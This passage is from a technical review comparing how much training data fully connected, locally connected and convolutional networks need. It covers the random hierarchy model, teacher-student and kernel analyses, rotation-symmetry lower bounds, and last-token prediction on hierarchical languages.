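Restricting an FCN to local patches, which makes it an LCN, reduces the data it needs by a factor of 2.8. Sharing weights across the patches, which makes it a CNN, reduces the requirement by another factor of 2.8. Taken at face value, locality and weight sharing contribute equally, each lowering the exponent of d by one half.

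This split is much less certain than it appears in the table, because the figures for the FCN and the LCN come from different studies. Tomasini and Wyart used batches of four examples instead of the 128 that Cagnetta and colleagues used, learning rates of 0.01 or 0.003, and momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next. The error thresholds also differ slightly, at 8.75% and 10% for eight classes. These differences could easily change a data requirement by a factor of two, which is most of the 2.8 in question. The comparison between LCNs and CNNs is safer because both come from the same study, but the formulas behind it don't specify the constants.

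The form of the LCN's factor matters even more for long inputs. If the true factor were s^(L−1), the LCN would need 16,384 examples in the running example, and its requirement would grow as d⁴, like the FCN's. Locality would then save only a constant factor of s, and weight sharing would account for all of the growth in the CNN's advantage over the FCN. Tasks with four or five levels would distinguish s^(L/2) from s^(L−1), because at s = 2 and five levels the factors are 5.7 and 16. Separating the effects of locality and weight sharing convincingly would require training CNNs, LCNs and FCNs with identical settings on such tasks.

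### Why sharing weights might not help at all

The simplified calculation of one gradient step implies that weight sharing should make no difference on the RHM. Cagnetta and colleagues considered what would change if one shared filter learned from all s^(L−1) patches of every example instead of only the first.

The filter would have s^(L−1) times as many groups to count, which would reduce the sampling noise by a factor of √(s^(L−1)). But the signal would shrink by the same factor, because a group that favours one class in the first patch may favour another class in the second. In the small task, for example, class 1 produces A B or C A and class 2 produces B B or A C, so the share of occurrences that belong to class 1 is as follows.

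| Parent | As first pair | As second pair | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A pair from C determines the class when its position is known, but knowing only that the pair occurred somewhere in the input gives no information about the class. After pooling, the three parents' percentages are closer together but still different, so a learner can tell their pairs apart.

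The running example has four patches, so pooling halves both the signal and the noise. With 4,096 examples, both fall from about 35% to about 18%. They are still equal, and the number of examples needed to detect synonyms remains n_c·m^L.

The experiments nevertheless found that LCNs need more data than CNNs. The CNN's measured requirement agrees with the calculation, so only the LCN's excess needs explaining. Several differences between the calculation and full training could produce it. An LCN has to merge synonyms correctly in every patch, whereas the single-patch calculation only requires success in one. The simplified shared filter also treats all patches alike, while the second layer of a deep CNN has different weights for the left and right patches, so opposite clues need not cancel.

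Full training also reuses the same examples over many steps until the network fits them, and an LCN has more freedom to fit them with weights that work at only one position. The LCN's number of weights is unlikely to explain this alone, though. With 512 channels in the running example, the LCN has about 1.6 million weights and the CNN about 1.1 million, both far more than they need to fit the training set. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against one another.

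### When every position teaches the same lesson

Weight sharing should help most when evidence from different positions adds up instead of partly cancelling. In October 2026, Mori and Weber analysed a task like this in which they could calculate the whole course of training.

In Mori and Weber's model, a fixed CNN called the teacher generates the correct outputs, and a second network called the student learns to reproduce them. The input has q positions with D random numbers at each. (They write P for the number of positions, but this report uses P for the training set size.) The teacher applies one filter at every position, passes each result through an S-shaped function and sums the resulting values. The student is either a CNN or an LCN. Each training step uses a new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. When D is very large, a set of differential equations describes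 the training exactly, and simulations with D = 1,000 already agree with these equations.

If the positions are statistically independent, the LCN goes through the same sequence of errors as the CNN but needs exactly q times as many examples. With four positions, an LCN that has seen 40,000 examples has the same error as a CNN that has seen 10,000. This is because each example adjusts the CNN's shared filter q times, once per position, but adjusts each of the LCN's q filters only once. The match is exact even when the learning rate is large enough for randomness in the examples to disturb training noticeably. It requires the initial weights to have the same statistics at every position, which is almost perfectly true of random weights when D is large.

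The teacher uses the same filter everywhere and adds the results, so a pattern has the same effect on the output wherever it occurs. These effects don't cancel, so weight sharing saves the full factor of q. On the RHM, the lowest rules are the same everywhere, but a group's effect on the label depends on its position. In the running example, which has four input patches, the measured ratio of about 2.8 lies between 1, the value from the one-step calculation, and 4, the value if the evidence from all patches added up perfectly.

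### Filters that are too large

Mori and Weber tested locality by giving the CNN student a larger filter than the teacher's. They solved the equations numerically and found that the student needs a number of examples proportional to D if its filter is the same size as the teacher's, and proportional to D·log D if its filter is larger. If D rises from a thousand to a million, the student needs 1,000 times as many examples with the same-size filter and 2,000 times as many with the larger one.

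The logarithm arises because the larger filter can reproduce the teacher in more than one way. Suppose that the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. The student can match the teacher by placing the correct weights at the left, middle or right of its filter and setting the rest to zero. Left and right are mirror images, and the random initial weights favour one over the other only slightly, by an amount of order 1/√D. Training first reaches a symmetric compromise with a large error and stays near it while this initial difference grows exponentially. The time the difference takes to become large enough to break the symmetry is proportional to log D. A filter of the right size allows only one placement, so training doesn't have this delay.

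The logarithm is not directly comparable to weight sharing's factor of q, although it looks negligible beside it. The number of positions stays fixed while D grows, so the logarithm describes the effect of having more numbers at each position. The factors s^(L/2) and s^L on the RHM measure the effect of longer inputs. The students with larger filters also shared their weights. The result therefore shows that unnecessary connections increase the amount of data needed even in a CNN, but it doesn't show how much locality reduces that amount for a network on a long input.

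### Correlated positions

Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be similar, and such correlations can reverse the ranking. When Mori and Weber gave every pair of positions a correlation of 0.5 and trained both students at the same learning rate, the LCN learned faster than the CNN, even though the LCN's filters are adjusted fewer times per example.

The LCN can also have a lower error than the CNN after very long training if the teacher's outputs contain random noise. The noise keeps disturbing the weights, so training at a constant learning rate leaves a small permanent error. The errors in the LCN's filters are independent and partly cancel when the outputs are summed. The CNN uses the same filter at every position, so when the inputs at different positions are similar, the output errors are similar too and add up. For small learning rates, the LCN's permanent error grows in proportion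 to q, while the CNN's grows roughly as q². With six positions and a correlation of 0.5, the formulas give a CNN error about 3.2 times the LCN's.

However, comparing the architectures at equal learning rates is unfair, because the permanent error is proportional to the learning rate and a CNN can reduce it by using a lower one. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant learning rate for each network and each length of training, the LCN had lower error only if training was short or the correlation was strong. With long training, the CNN had lower error. When the positions were correlated, the CNN's best learning rate was always lower than the LCN's, so tuning the rate for an LCN and reusing it for a CNN would underestimate the benefit of weight sharing.

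This effect is unlikely to distort the LCN's figure of 11,600 for the running example, since the symbols there are uncorrelated. It could matter more for photographs. The analysis doesn't directly cover either case, because it studies networks that have a single hidden layer, take random Gaussian inputs, output numbers instead of classes, and see each example only once.

### Locality and the learning curve

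In the lazy regime, there is a sharper distinction between locality and weight sharing. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied kernel methods that correspond to very wide CNNs and LCNs with one hidden layer. The target is again a sum over positions, in which the same random function applies to every patch of t neighbouring inputs. The learner's patches have w inputs each, with w at least as large as t. For a target whose smoothness has the exponent α, they found that the error falls as

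P^(−α/w).

The exponent depends on the size of the learner's patches, not on the input length d, and is the same for a CNN and an LCN. Removing weight sharing multiplies the number of examples needed by the number of patches, at every level of error.

Here a kernel method learns waves in order of increasing frequency, and P examples are enough to learn roughly the first P waves. The number of waves with frequencies up to k on a patch of w inputs grows as k^w, so P examples cover frequencies up to about P^(1/w). The error comes from the waves not yet learned. For a target of smoothness α, it falls as k^(−α), and substituting P^(1/w) for k gives P^(−α/w). An LCN has a separate set of waves for each of its n patches and has to divide its examples among them. This replaces P with P/n, which multiplies the number of examples needed for a given error by n but leaves the exponent unchanged.

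Suppose the input has nine numbers, a patch of three starts at each of them (wrapping around at the end), and α = 1. If the CNN kernel reaches a given error with 1,000 examples, the other requirements are as follows.

| Kernel | Examples for that error | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, patches of three | 1,000 | 8 times |
| LCN, patches of three | 9,000 | 8 times |
| Fully connected (w = 9) | not given by the exponent | 512 times |

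The LCN needs nine times as many examples as the CNN at any target error, while the fully connected kernel's disadvantage grows as the target error shrinks. In simulations with up to 8,192 examples, the learning curves had the predicted slopes, and the CNN and LCN curves coincided once Favero and colleagues divided the LCN's number of examples by the number of patches. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. However, a second calculation, which adds a penalty on complicated solutions and relies on an assumption about the waves, also gives an exponent that depends on w and not on d.

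These kernels perform poorly when their assumptions about the target are wrong. If the learner's patches are smaller than the target's, the error eventually stops falling, no matter how many examples there are. The CNN kernel's error also stops falling if the target applies a different function at each position, but the LCN kernel handles that case without difficulty.

Favero's 2025 thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, presents the result again as its first example of how networks can escape the curse of dimensionality. Mori and Weber add that separate weights can also multiply the amount of data needed by the number of positions in a network that learns its features.

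Losing locality increases the number of examples needed far more for a kernel method than for a network that learns its features. Without patches, the kernel method's exponent shrinks from α/w to α/d, so the number of examples needed for a given error grows exponentially with the input length. On the RHM, a deep FCN in the feature learning regime also has no patches, but its measured disadvantage compared with an LCN is only about s^(L/2), the square root of the input length. The FCN can apparently use some additional examples to learn which inputs belong together, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

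## Proved gaps between fully connected and convolutional learners

Several groups have proved that FCNs need more data than CNNs on tasks simpler than the RHM, and that locality and weight sharing both contribute to the gap. Most of these proofs use a symmetry of gradient descent. Rotating all the inputs does not change how well an FCN learns, so the network cannot favour the original axes, along which the task is simple. Nobody has proved the gap that Cagnetta and colleagues measured between deep FCNs and matched CNNs on the RHM.

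### Training an FCN on rotated inputs

Rotating an input replaces its d numbers with d weighted sums of them and preserves all lengths and angles. When d = 2, a quarter turn changes (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), so the input (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). A first-layer unit with weights (3, 1) computes 6 + 1 = 7 for the original input. The same quarter turn changes the weights to (−1, 3), and the unit then computes 1 + 6 = 7 for the rotated input.

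Lahoti and colleagues use this fact in a thought experiment. One FCN is trained on the original inputs and another on rotated inputs. The second network starts with the same weights as the first, except that its first layer is rotated in the same way as the inputs. Every first-layer unit then computes the same sum in both networks, so their outputs and errors are the same. The gradient for a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the second network's gradient is a rotated version of the first's. The two sets of weights therefore still differ only by the rotation after every training step. Once trained, the second network gives the same answer for the rotated x as the first gives for x.

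If an FCN's initial first-layer weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, any rotation of them is equally likely, since the probability of a weight vector depends only on its length. The FCN therefore learns a task and any rotated copy of it equally well on average. This holds at any depth because only the first layer reads the inputs. A CNN lacks this symmetry because rotating its weights would fill in the zeros and break up the repeated values that make it a CNN.

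An FCN trained this way can use only the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. Li and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a very easy task. Each input has a single nonzero number, +1 or −1, in one of d positions, and the label is its sign. After fewer than d/2 examples, at least half the positions are still new. An input with its nonzero number in a new position is at right angles to every training example, whatever its sign, so the FCN can only guess. Its overall error is therefore at least 25%. A CNN that multiplies every number by one shared weight and adds up the results needs only one example to find the right sign for that weight.

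### A gap that grows as d²

In their main theorem, Li and colleagues (2020) considered inputs of d independent Gaussian numbers. The label is +1 if the squares of the numbers in the first half sum to more than those in the second half, and −1 otherwise. They proved that any learner with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain constant error. The number of examples a small CNN needs does not depend on d.

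The proof uses the symmetry to set up a counting argument. A learner that does well on this task does equally well on every rotated copy, so it must be able to distinguish the copies. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so only the labels can show which copy the learner was given.

The task has very many rotated copies. Since x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), rotating each pair of matching inputs from the two halves by 45° produces a task whose label is the sign of x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, where the x's are the first half and the y's the second. Each further rotation of the second half gives a different task. A rotation of d/2 numbers has (d/2)(d/2 − 1)/2 independent angles, or 124,750 for d = 1,000. The learner must find each angle to a fixed precision, which takes a fixed number of bits, and each label provides at most one bit, so the number of examples must grow as d².

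The CNN in the theorem squares the inputs, adds them up over each half and learns only how to combine the two totals. The split into halves is built into its design, whereas an FCN has to discover it. To reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ, the CNN needs on the order of (1/ε)(log 1/ε + log 1/δ) examples.

In a regression version, the target is a weighted sum of the squares, α₁x₁² + … + α_d x_d², with unknown weights. A rotated copy of this target can contain every product of two inputs, so it has about d²/2 coefficients instead of d. Li and colleagues proved that a learner with rotational symmetry needs at least about (1 − ε)·d²/2 examples to reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of its initial value, while a suitable CNN needs at most d. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the first learner needs at least about 450,000 examples and the CNN at most 1,000.

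### Which training methods the argument covers

The rotation argument applies to FCNs of any depth and width trained by stochastic gradient descent, provided that the initial first-layer weights are Gaussian. It still holds with momentum, any learning rate schedule, and a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

Adam and AdaGrad, two popular methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight, break the rotation symmetry. Their steps depend on the size of each weight's own gradients, so the choice of axes matters. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights also breaks the symmetry. A smaller symmetry remains in these cases, because reordering the inputs still makes no difference on average.

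For these methods, Li and colleagues proved a weaker bound on another task. Each input is a row of d pixels, two of them white, and the network has to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. An FCN needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error of 25%. A CNN needs about log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples, where δ is the chance of failure, whatever the length of the row. For a 99% chance of success, that is nine examples.

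The true requirement with Adam may be much higher than this bound. Liossatos, in *Identifying a Sample Complexity Gap Between Convolutional and Fully Connected Neural Networks*, trained both architectures with Adam on the sum-of-squares task until they reached 80% accuracy. The number of examples needed grew roughly as d^3.36 for an FCN with one hidden layer and as d^0.46 for a CNN with a similar number of weights. These exponents are rough because they come from five runs per size, hand-chosen learning rates and, for the FCN, images of only 16 to 256 pixels. Still, this more ordinary CNN needed more data for larger images, which suggests that the constant requirement in the theorem depends on a CNN designed for the task.

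Other work has extended the rotation argument to tasks unrelated to images, such as learning *sparse* targets, which depend on only a few of the inputs. In the simplest case, the label equals one of d Gaussian inputs. A learner that may use the original axes can solve this from one example by checking which input equals the label. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) proves that a learner with the rotation symmetry has a squared error of at least (1 − P/d)² after P examples, which is 25% when P is half of d.

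That bound disappears once P reaches d. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) shows that the disadvantage persists beyond this point if the labels contain noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar result for classification with the logistic loss, a standard training objective. The gap also appears in its experiments when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, but there is no proof yet for that case.

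### Separate bounds for locality and weight sharing

The task of Li and colleagues shows what an FCN loses against a CNN, but not how much of the loss comes from missing patches and how much from unshared weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) compares all three architectures on one regression task. The input is 4d Gaussian numbers, grouped in pairs. Each pair gives a difference, the square of its first number minus the square of its second. The target is the sum of these differences over one half of the input times the sum over the other half.

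On this task, an FCN trained by stochastic gradient descent needs at least on the order of d² examples. An LCN needs at least on the order of d, and that many are enough up to logarithmic factors. A CNN needs only about log² d. Doubling the input size quadruples the FCN's minimum and doubles the LCN's, but barely changes the CNN's requirement.

The three networks have different symmetries. The FCN has no built-in preference for the task over any rotated copy, and specifying a rotation of 4d numbers takes about 8d² angles. An LCN with patches of two numbers has the pairs built in, but each patch has its own weights, with the same initial distribution for both inputs. Swapping the two numbers within any one pair therefore makes no difference to the LCN on average, but it reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so the LCN has to learn 2d signs one by one. A CNN applies the same filter to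 every pair, so it has to learn the sign only once.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The lower bounds are proportional to the variance of the label noise, so they are uninformative for noiseless data. The upper bounds apply to the network that best fits the data under a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent might not find that network. The summary also understates the effect of the logarithms. Wang and Wu's full bound for the LCN grows as d·log⁴ d. Even with all constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, this is smaller than d² only for d above about 5,500, or inputs of 22,000 numbers, so the theorem describes how the data requirement grows, not how much data is needed for images of ordinary size.

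Lahoti and colleagues objected that in both earlier tasks the gap comes from an interaction between the two halves of the input, whereas the label of a photograph usually depends on a local object that can appear in different places. In 2024 they designed a task that resembles photographs in this way. Each input has k patches of p numbers. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to the whole input.

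Their bounds, up to constants and logarithms, are as follows. Both numerical columns use σ = 1 and inputs of 1,000 numbers.

| Network | Bound | 10 patches of 100 | 100 patches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | at least σ²k²p | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| LCN | at least σ²kp | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LCN | at most σ²k(k + p) | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| CNN | at most σ²(k + p) | 110 | 110 |

Only one example in k has the pattern in any given patch. For an FCN, the pattern's k possible locations are k unrelated directions in a space of kp dimensions, and it has to learn each almost independently. Estimating a direction in kp dimensions takes about σ²kp examples, and doing so for k locations takes k times as many. An LCN's architecture specifies which p numbers form a patch, so it has to search only p dimensions for each location. A CNN can use all the examples to learn a single pattern.

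If the CNN's bound were σ²p, as this reasoning suggests, locality and weight sharing would each save a factor of k. The extra k in k + p comes from the analysis of gradient descent, though Lahoti and colleagues think efficient algorithms may really need it. This extra term weakens the separate comparisons for inputs with many small patches. In the last column of the table, the proved advantage is a factor of about nine both for an LCN over an FCN and for a CNN over an LCN.

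This is still the closest of the three comparisons to ordinary training. The upper bounds apply to networks that learn by gradient descent, although in two carefully designed steps and with an activation function that filters out weak signals. Because the inputs are not plain Gaussian noise, Lahoti and colleagues could not rely on the input distribution staying the same after a rotation, and needed a new proof technique. All their networks have a single hidden layer, and they left the role of depth to future work.

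### Two results that are easily mistaken for a gap in data

*How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional Neural Network?* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier comparison of how much data CNNs and FCNs need, but it did not prove a gap. It covered networks without nonlinear functions. To reach an error of ε, learning a filter of w numbers, applied across an input of d numbers and averaged, takes about w/ε² examples, while learning a general linear function of d numbers takes about d/ε². With w = 9, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, these come to 900 and 100,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

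These figures are for different problems. The larger one is the number of examples needed to learn the hardest linear functions, and most linear functions of 1,000 numbers cannot be produced by a filter with only nine. A fully connected learner might need far fewer examples for the functions that a small filter can produce. Li and colleagues raised this objection, so they compared both networks on the same task.

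The main theorem fixes a single task that is hard for every training method with the rotation symmetry. This is stronger than showing that, for each way of training an FCN, some input distribution makes the sum-of-squares function hard to learn, which is fairly easy to prove. Under that weaker result, the hard distribution might differ between methods, so a user could switch to another method whenever one failed.

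Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, proved a gap in computation. In their task, the label depends on about log n consecutive bits out of n. Gradient descent on a CNN of moderate size learns any such rule in a moderate number of steps, and an LCN does equally well. For an FCN, they considered the parity of the relevant bits, a function that matched CNNs also fail to learn when an RHM task has no correlations. The FCN's gradient is so small at the start of training that the network cannot make progress unless it has an enormous number of units.

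The reason is again a symmetry. Reordering the bits makes no difference to an FCN on average, so finding ten adjacent bits among 1,024 is as hard for it as finding any other ten. There are about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten positions, and their parities are uncorrelated, so the random initial network can't be noticeably correlated with more than a few of them. If the activation function never exceeds 1, the expected squared gradient for each output weight is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

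More data would not help, because this gradient is already the average over all possible inputs. The FCN's difficulty lies in the search, since it needs only slightly more information than a convolutional learner. A rule for ten bits is a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and the position of a window of adjacent bits adds about 10 bits of information, for a total of 1,034. A learner that doesn't know the order of the inputs has to identify one set out of 3 × 10²³ instead, which takes 78 bits and raises the total to 1,102. With unlimited computing time, both kinds of learner would therefore need similar amounts of data, so Lahoti and colleagues do not count this result as a lower bound on the number of examples.

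Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also tested the idea on rows of handwritten digits, labeled by the parity of the three middle digits. CNNs and LCNs learned the task at every length they tried, but FCNs did no better than chance with 19 digits. When the label instead depended on the first, middle and last digits, FCNs did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did badly on long ones. The advantage of CNNs and LCNs therefore depended on the position of the relevant digits.

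### Small patches and stable training

The rotation argument shows that an FCN fails to use information that is built into a CNN. A 2026 result instead concerns which solutions gradient descent can settle on. Gradient descent with step size η can settle at a minimum only if the training loss is not too sharply curved there. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more if λ exceeds 2/η. The largest curvature of a network's loss often rises during training until it hovers near this limit, known as the edge of stability.

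In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer whose curvature is at or below the stability limit. Each unit reads patches of w numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. They proved that if w is small compared with d, the difference between training error and test error falls roughly as P^(−1/6). Halving the difference takes 64 times as many examples, but the exponent does not get worse as d grows. For FCNs on the same inputs, the stability condition gives no useful guarantee.

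The explanation is that patches crowd together around the origin, because a small part of a high-dimensional vector of length 1 is usually close to zero. A unit can hardly respond to one patch without responding to many others. Liang and colleagues showed that stability limits the weights of units that respond to many patches, while units that respond to very few can have large weights and memorise individual examples. The units in an FCN receive whole inputs, which lie on the surface of the sphere, where a unit can easily single out one input.

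Small patches do not always have this benefit. Suppose that no patch has length greater than 1, and that every training example with a nonzero label contains a patch of length 1 that occurs nowhere else. Liang and colleagues constructed networks that fit any labels on such data perfectly and still satisfy the stability condition. The choice of patches also matters. In one of their examples, a row of nine inputs has a number at every third position and zeros elsewhere. Each patch of three neighbouring inputs contains one of the three numbers, and all the patches lie on a line. A patch made up of every third input can contain all three numbers, and the patches then cover a sphere, where memorising is easy.

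Photographs seem to fit the favourable case. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Liang and colleagues found that three of 27 directions account for 90% of the variation among 3 × 3 pixel patches, whereas it takes over 100 directions to account for as much of the variation among whole images.

The theorem concerns locality, since a version without weight sharing also holds. It makes no assumption about the labels, so it is general, but it bounds only the difference between training and test error. It does not show that a stable network can reach a low training error on a given task. The constants in the bound may also depend on d. FCNs lack a similar guarantee because some stable FCNs memorise their data, but this does not show that gradient descent finds one of them. The result therefore gives a reason to expect CNNs to overfit less, but it does not quantify how many more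 examples an FCN needs.

### Whether rotations explain the factor s^L

The rotation symmetry also applies to the RHM. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their FCNs with stochastic gradient descent, which preserves the symmetry if the initial weights are Gaussian. In the running example, the angle between two inputs depends only on how many of their eight positions have matching symbols, so such an FCN in effect learns from the labels and a table of these match counts. It receives no information about how many positions the input has or which of them are neighbours.

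However, Li and colleagues' proof does not apply to the RHM, because it requires an input distribution that stays the same under rotation. A rotated RHM input no longer consists of ones and zeros, so a learner could in principle work out the rotation from unlabeled inputs.

Even if it could not, counting rotations would give too small a number. A rotation of 64 numbers has 64 · 63/2 = 2,016 angles. If an FCN needed one example per angle to find the right axes, it would need 2,016 examples. The next table compares that number with the two formulas for n_c = v = m = 8 and s = 2.

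| Levels L | Numbers per input | Angles | Matched CNN | Deep FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 128 | 8,128 | 32,768 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 256 | 32,640 | 262,144 | 8,388,608 |

Each extra level multiplies the number of angles by about four and the amount of data the matched CNN needs by eight. The data needed to find the axes soon becomes small compared with the data needed to learn the rules, so a lower bound based on counting angles would not even show that an FCN needs more data than a CNN. For long inputs, it could show this only if m were smaller than s², which is 4 here. The measured factor s^L multiplies the data needed to learn the rules, whereas counting angles gives a separate amount to add to it.

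The patch task of Lahoti and colleagues is a better model in this respect. Full connectivity does multiply the number of examples needed there, because the network has to detect a weak signal in noise, and the number of examples this takes is proportional to the number of dimensions it has to search. On the RHM, a first-layer unit of an FCN searches the whole input instead of one patch. The whole input has s^(L−1) times as many dimensions, which is the same factor as in the rough estimate based on sampling noise. Turning this into a proof would be difficult, because every patch of an RHM input carries a signal, the "noise" consists of other signals, and a single hidden layer is not enough to solve the task.

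Nobody appears to have derived the factor s^L, from symmetry or otherwise. In October 2026, Mori and Weber reviewed the known theoretical gaps between fully connected networks (FCNs) and convolutional networks, and listed no result for FCNs on hierarchical data.

Training FCNs with Adam could test whether rotation symmetry causes the gap, because FCNs trained this way lack that symmetry. If it is the cause, they should need fewer than 32,768 training examples for the running example. Applying one fixed random rotation to all the inputs should remove Adam's advantage without changing the results of stochastic gradient descent. If Adam also needs 32,768 examples without the rotation, the cause must be something both methods share, such as insensitivity to the order of the input coordinates.

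## Predicting the next token: when architecture changes the exponent

In RHM classification, matching the network's wiring to the hierarchy cuts the number of training examples needed by a factor of about s^L, which depends only on the hierarchy's shape. The reduction can be larger when the network predicts a missing symbol, as language models do. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero et al., 2025) compared matched CNNs, LCNs and transformers on such a task. The CNN's error fell as a higher power of the number of examples, and its advantage grew with m, the number of rules per symbol.

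### The last-token task

The data are ordinary RHM strings without class labels. The network receives every symbol except the last and assigns a probability to each of the v possible values of the missing symbol. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct symbol. Assigning equal probabilities to all v values gives a loss of ln v.

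The running example is unsuitable here because its symbols are uncorrelated. A suitable task must have f < 1, where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of possible groups that the rules use. One task in the experiments has 16 symbols per vocabulary, four rules per symbol, groups of two and four levels (v = 16, m = 4, s = 2, L = 4), so f is 1/4. Its rules can generate about 17 billion different strings, each with 16 symbols, x₁ to x₁₆.

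All 15 visible symbols contain some information about x₁₆, but a learner that uses the hierarchy can reduce them to four symbols: x₁₅ and the three hidden symbols above x₁₃–x₁₄, x₉–x₁₂ and x₁–x₈, respectively. A learner that instead tabulates whole contexts would need examples of exponentially many contexts.

### Counting the rules between a pair and the target

Swapping synonyms in the visible part of the string does not change the probabilities for x₁₆. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each value of x₁₆, just as it can use class labels in classification. The counts are more informative for pairs closer to x₁₆ in the tree.

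Three rules connect the pair x₁₃x₁₄ with x₁₆: the one that produced the pair, the one that produced x₁₅x₁₆, and the one that produced the parents of both pairs. Each additional level between the visible symbols and the shared ancestor adds one rule on each side. If that ancestor is ℓ + 1 levels above the visible symbols, 2ℓ + 1 rules connect the pair with the target.

The route count from classification also works here. The shared ancestor has v possible values and each rule on the path offers m choices, which makes v·m^(2ℓ+1) routes. They end in v·m possible groups combined with v possible last symbols, so each combination has m^(2ℓ)/v routes on average. The typical relative deviation from this average is

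signal ≈ (m^(2ℓ)/v)^(−1/2).

Among P examples, each combination occurs P/(v²·m) times on average, so

noise ≈ (P/(v²·m))^(−1/2).

The two are equal when P = v·m^(2ℓ+1). Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the variance of the correlations over random rules and found an additional factor of 1 − f, because the correlations vanish when the rules use every possible group. The number of examples needed to uncover level ℓ of the hierarchy in this way is therefore

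P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − f).

Apart from the factor 1 − f, this has the same form as the classification law n_c·m^L. Both laws multiply the number of possible target values by m once for every rule between a visible group and the target.

### Reusing rules far from the target

This threshold applies to a learner that learns the synonyms separately at each position. But in the RHM, the rules at a given level are the same at every position. A learner that shares information across positions can learn the lowest-level rules from x₁₃x₁₄, where the signal is strongest, and apply them to the whole string.

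Every visible pair then becomes a single hidden symbol, and x₉ to x₁₂ become one pair of hidden symbols. Only four rules connect this pair with x₁₆, instead of five. Once the learner has worked out the second-level rules there, it can apply them to x₁ to x₈, which become a pair connected with x₁₆ by five rules instead of seven. There is now always just one rule on the pair's side of the shared ancestor. The ℓ rules on the other side remain because the target is still a visible symbol. With the shared ancestor's own rule, this makes ℓ + 2 rules, and the threshold falls to

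P̄_ℓ = v·m^(ℓ+2)/(1 − f).

For the task with v = 16 and m = 4, the two formulas give:

| Part of the string | Level ℓ | Examples without sharing | Examples with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁₃ and x₁₄ | 1 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |
| x₉ to x₁₂ | 2 | about 22,000 | about 5,500 |
| x₁ to x₈ | 3 | about 350,000 | about 22,000 |

The ratio of the thresholds is m^(ℓ−1), or 16 at the third level. By coincidence, s^L is also 16 for this task. With m = 8 and v = 32, the ratio would rise to 64, while s^L would stay at 16.

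Uncovering the whole hierarchy (ℓ = L − 1) takes a number of examples proportional to m^(2L−1) without weight sharing and m^(L+1) with it. Since m^L is a power of the input length d, both requirements grow as powers of d. For m = 4, they grow as d⁴ without sharing and d² with it, and for m = 8, as d⁶ and d³, so sharing halves the exponent. In classification, if the measured factor of s^L holds for long inputs, correct wiring lowers the exponent by one regardless of the number of rules.

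Sharing rules matters more in the last-token task than in classification because the visible symbols are at different distances from the target. In classification, every group of visible symbols is L rules away from the label, so the lowest rules are equally hard to learn at every position. In the last-token task, one pair is three rules from the target and half of the string is seven rules away. A learner that can transfer rules from the easy position to the hard ones does not have to learn from the weakest signals.

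### From thresholds to the loss

The thresholds also predict how quickly the loss falls. Suppose that a learner knows only x₁₅. A wrong value for x₁₆ remains plausible if it forms a permitted pair with x₁₅, which happens with probability of about f. If the learner also knows the parent of x₁₃x₁₄, the parent of the supposed last pair must form a permitted pair with it, and this again has a probability of about f. Of the 15 wrong values, about 3.8 remain after one level, 0.9 after two and 0.2 after three. (No amount of context can rule out a value that turns the last pair into a synonym of the true one, so the best possible loss is above zero.)

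The excess loss, meaning the loss above the best possible value, therefore falls roughly as f^ℓ. Without sharing, P examples uncover about ℓ = ln P/(2·ln m) levels. Substituting this into f^ℓ gives an excess loss proportional to

P^(ln f/(2·ln m)).

With sharing, P examples uncover twice as many levels, so the excess loss is proportional to

P^(ln f/ln m).

Sharing always doubles the exponent. For v = 16 and m = 4, the exponent is −1/2 without sharing and −1 with it, so reducing the excess loss to a hundredth of its value takes 10,000 times as many examples without sharing and 100 times as many with it. For v = 32 and m = 8, f is still 1/4, but the exponents are −1/3 and −2/3.

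### What CNNs and transformers did

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the string. Each list starts as a combination of the symbol at that position and a learned code for the position. Every layer then updates the lists using weighted averages of values computed at all positions, and it calculates the weights, known as attention, from the current lists.

Cagnetta and colleagues used four levels and groups of two throughout, and gave both kinds of network four layers. The CNNs received a constant in place of the missing symbol. The transformers had 16 attention heads per layer. Every training step used 128 new strings, so the number of examples was proportional to the number of steps.

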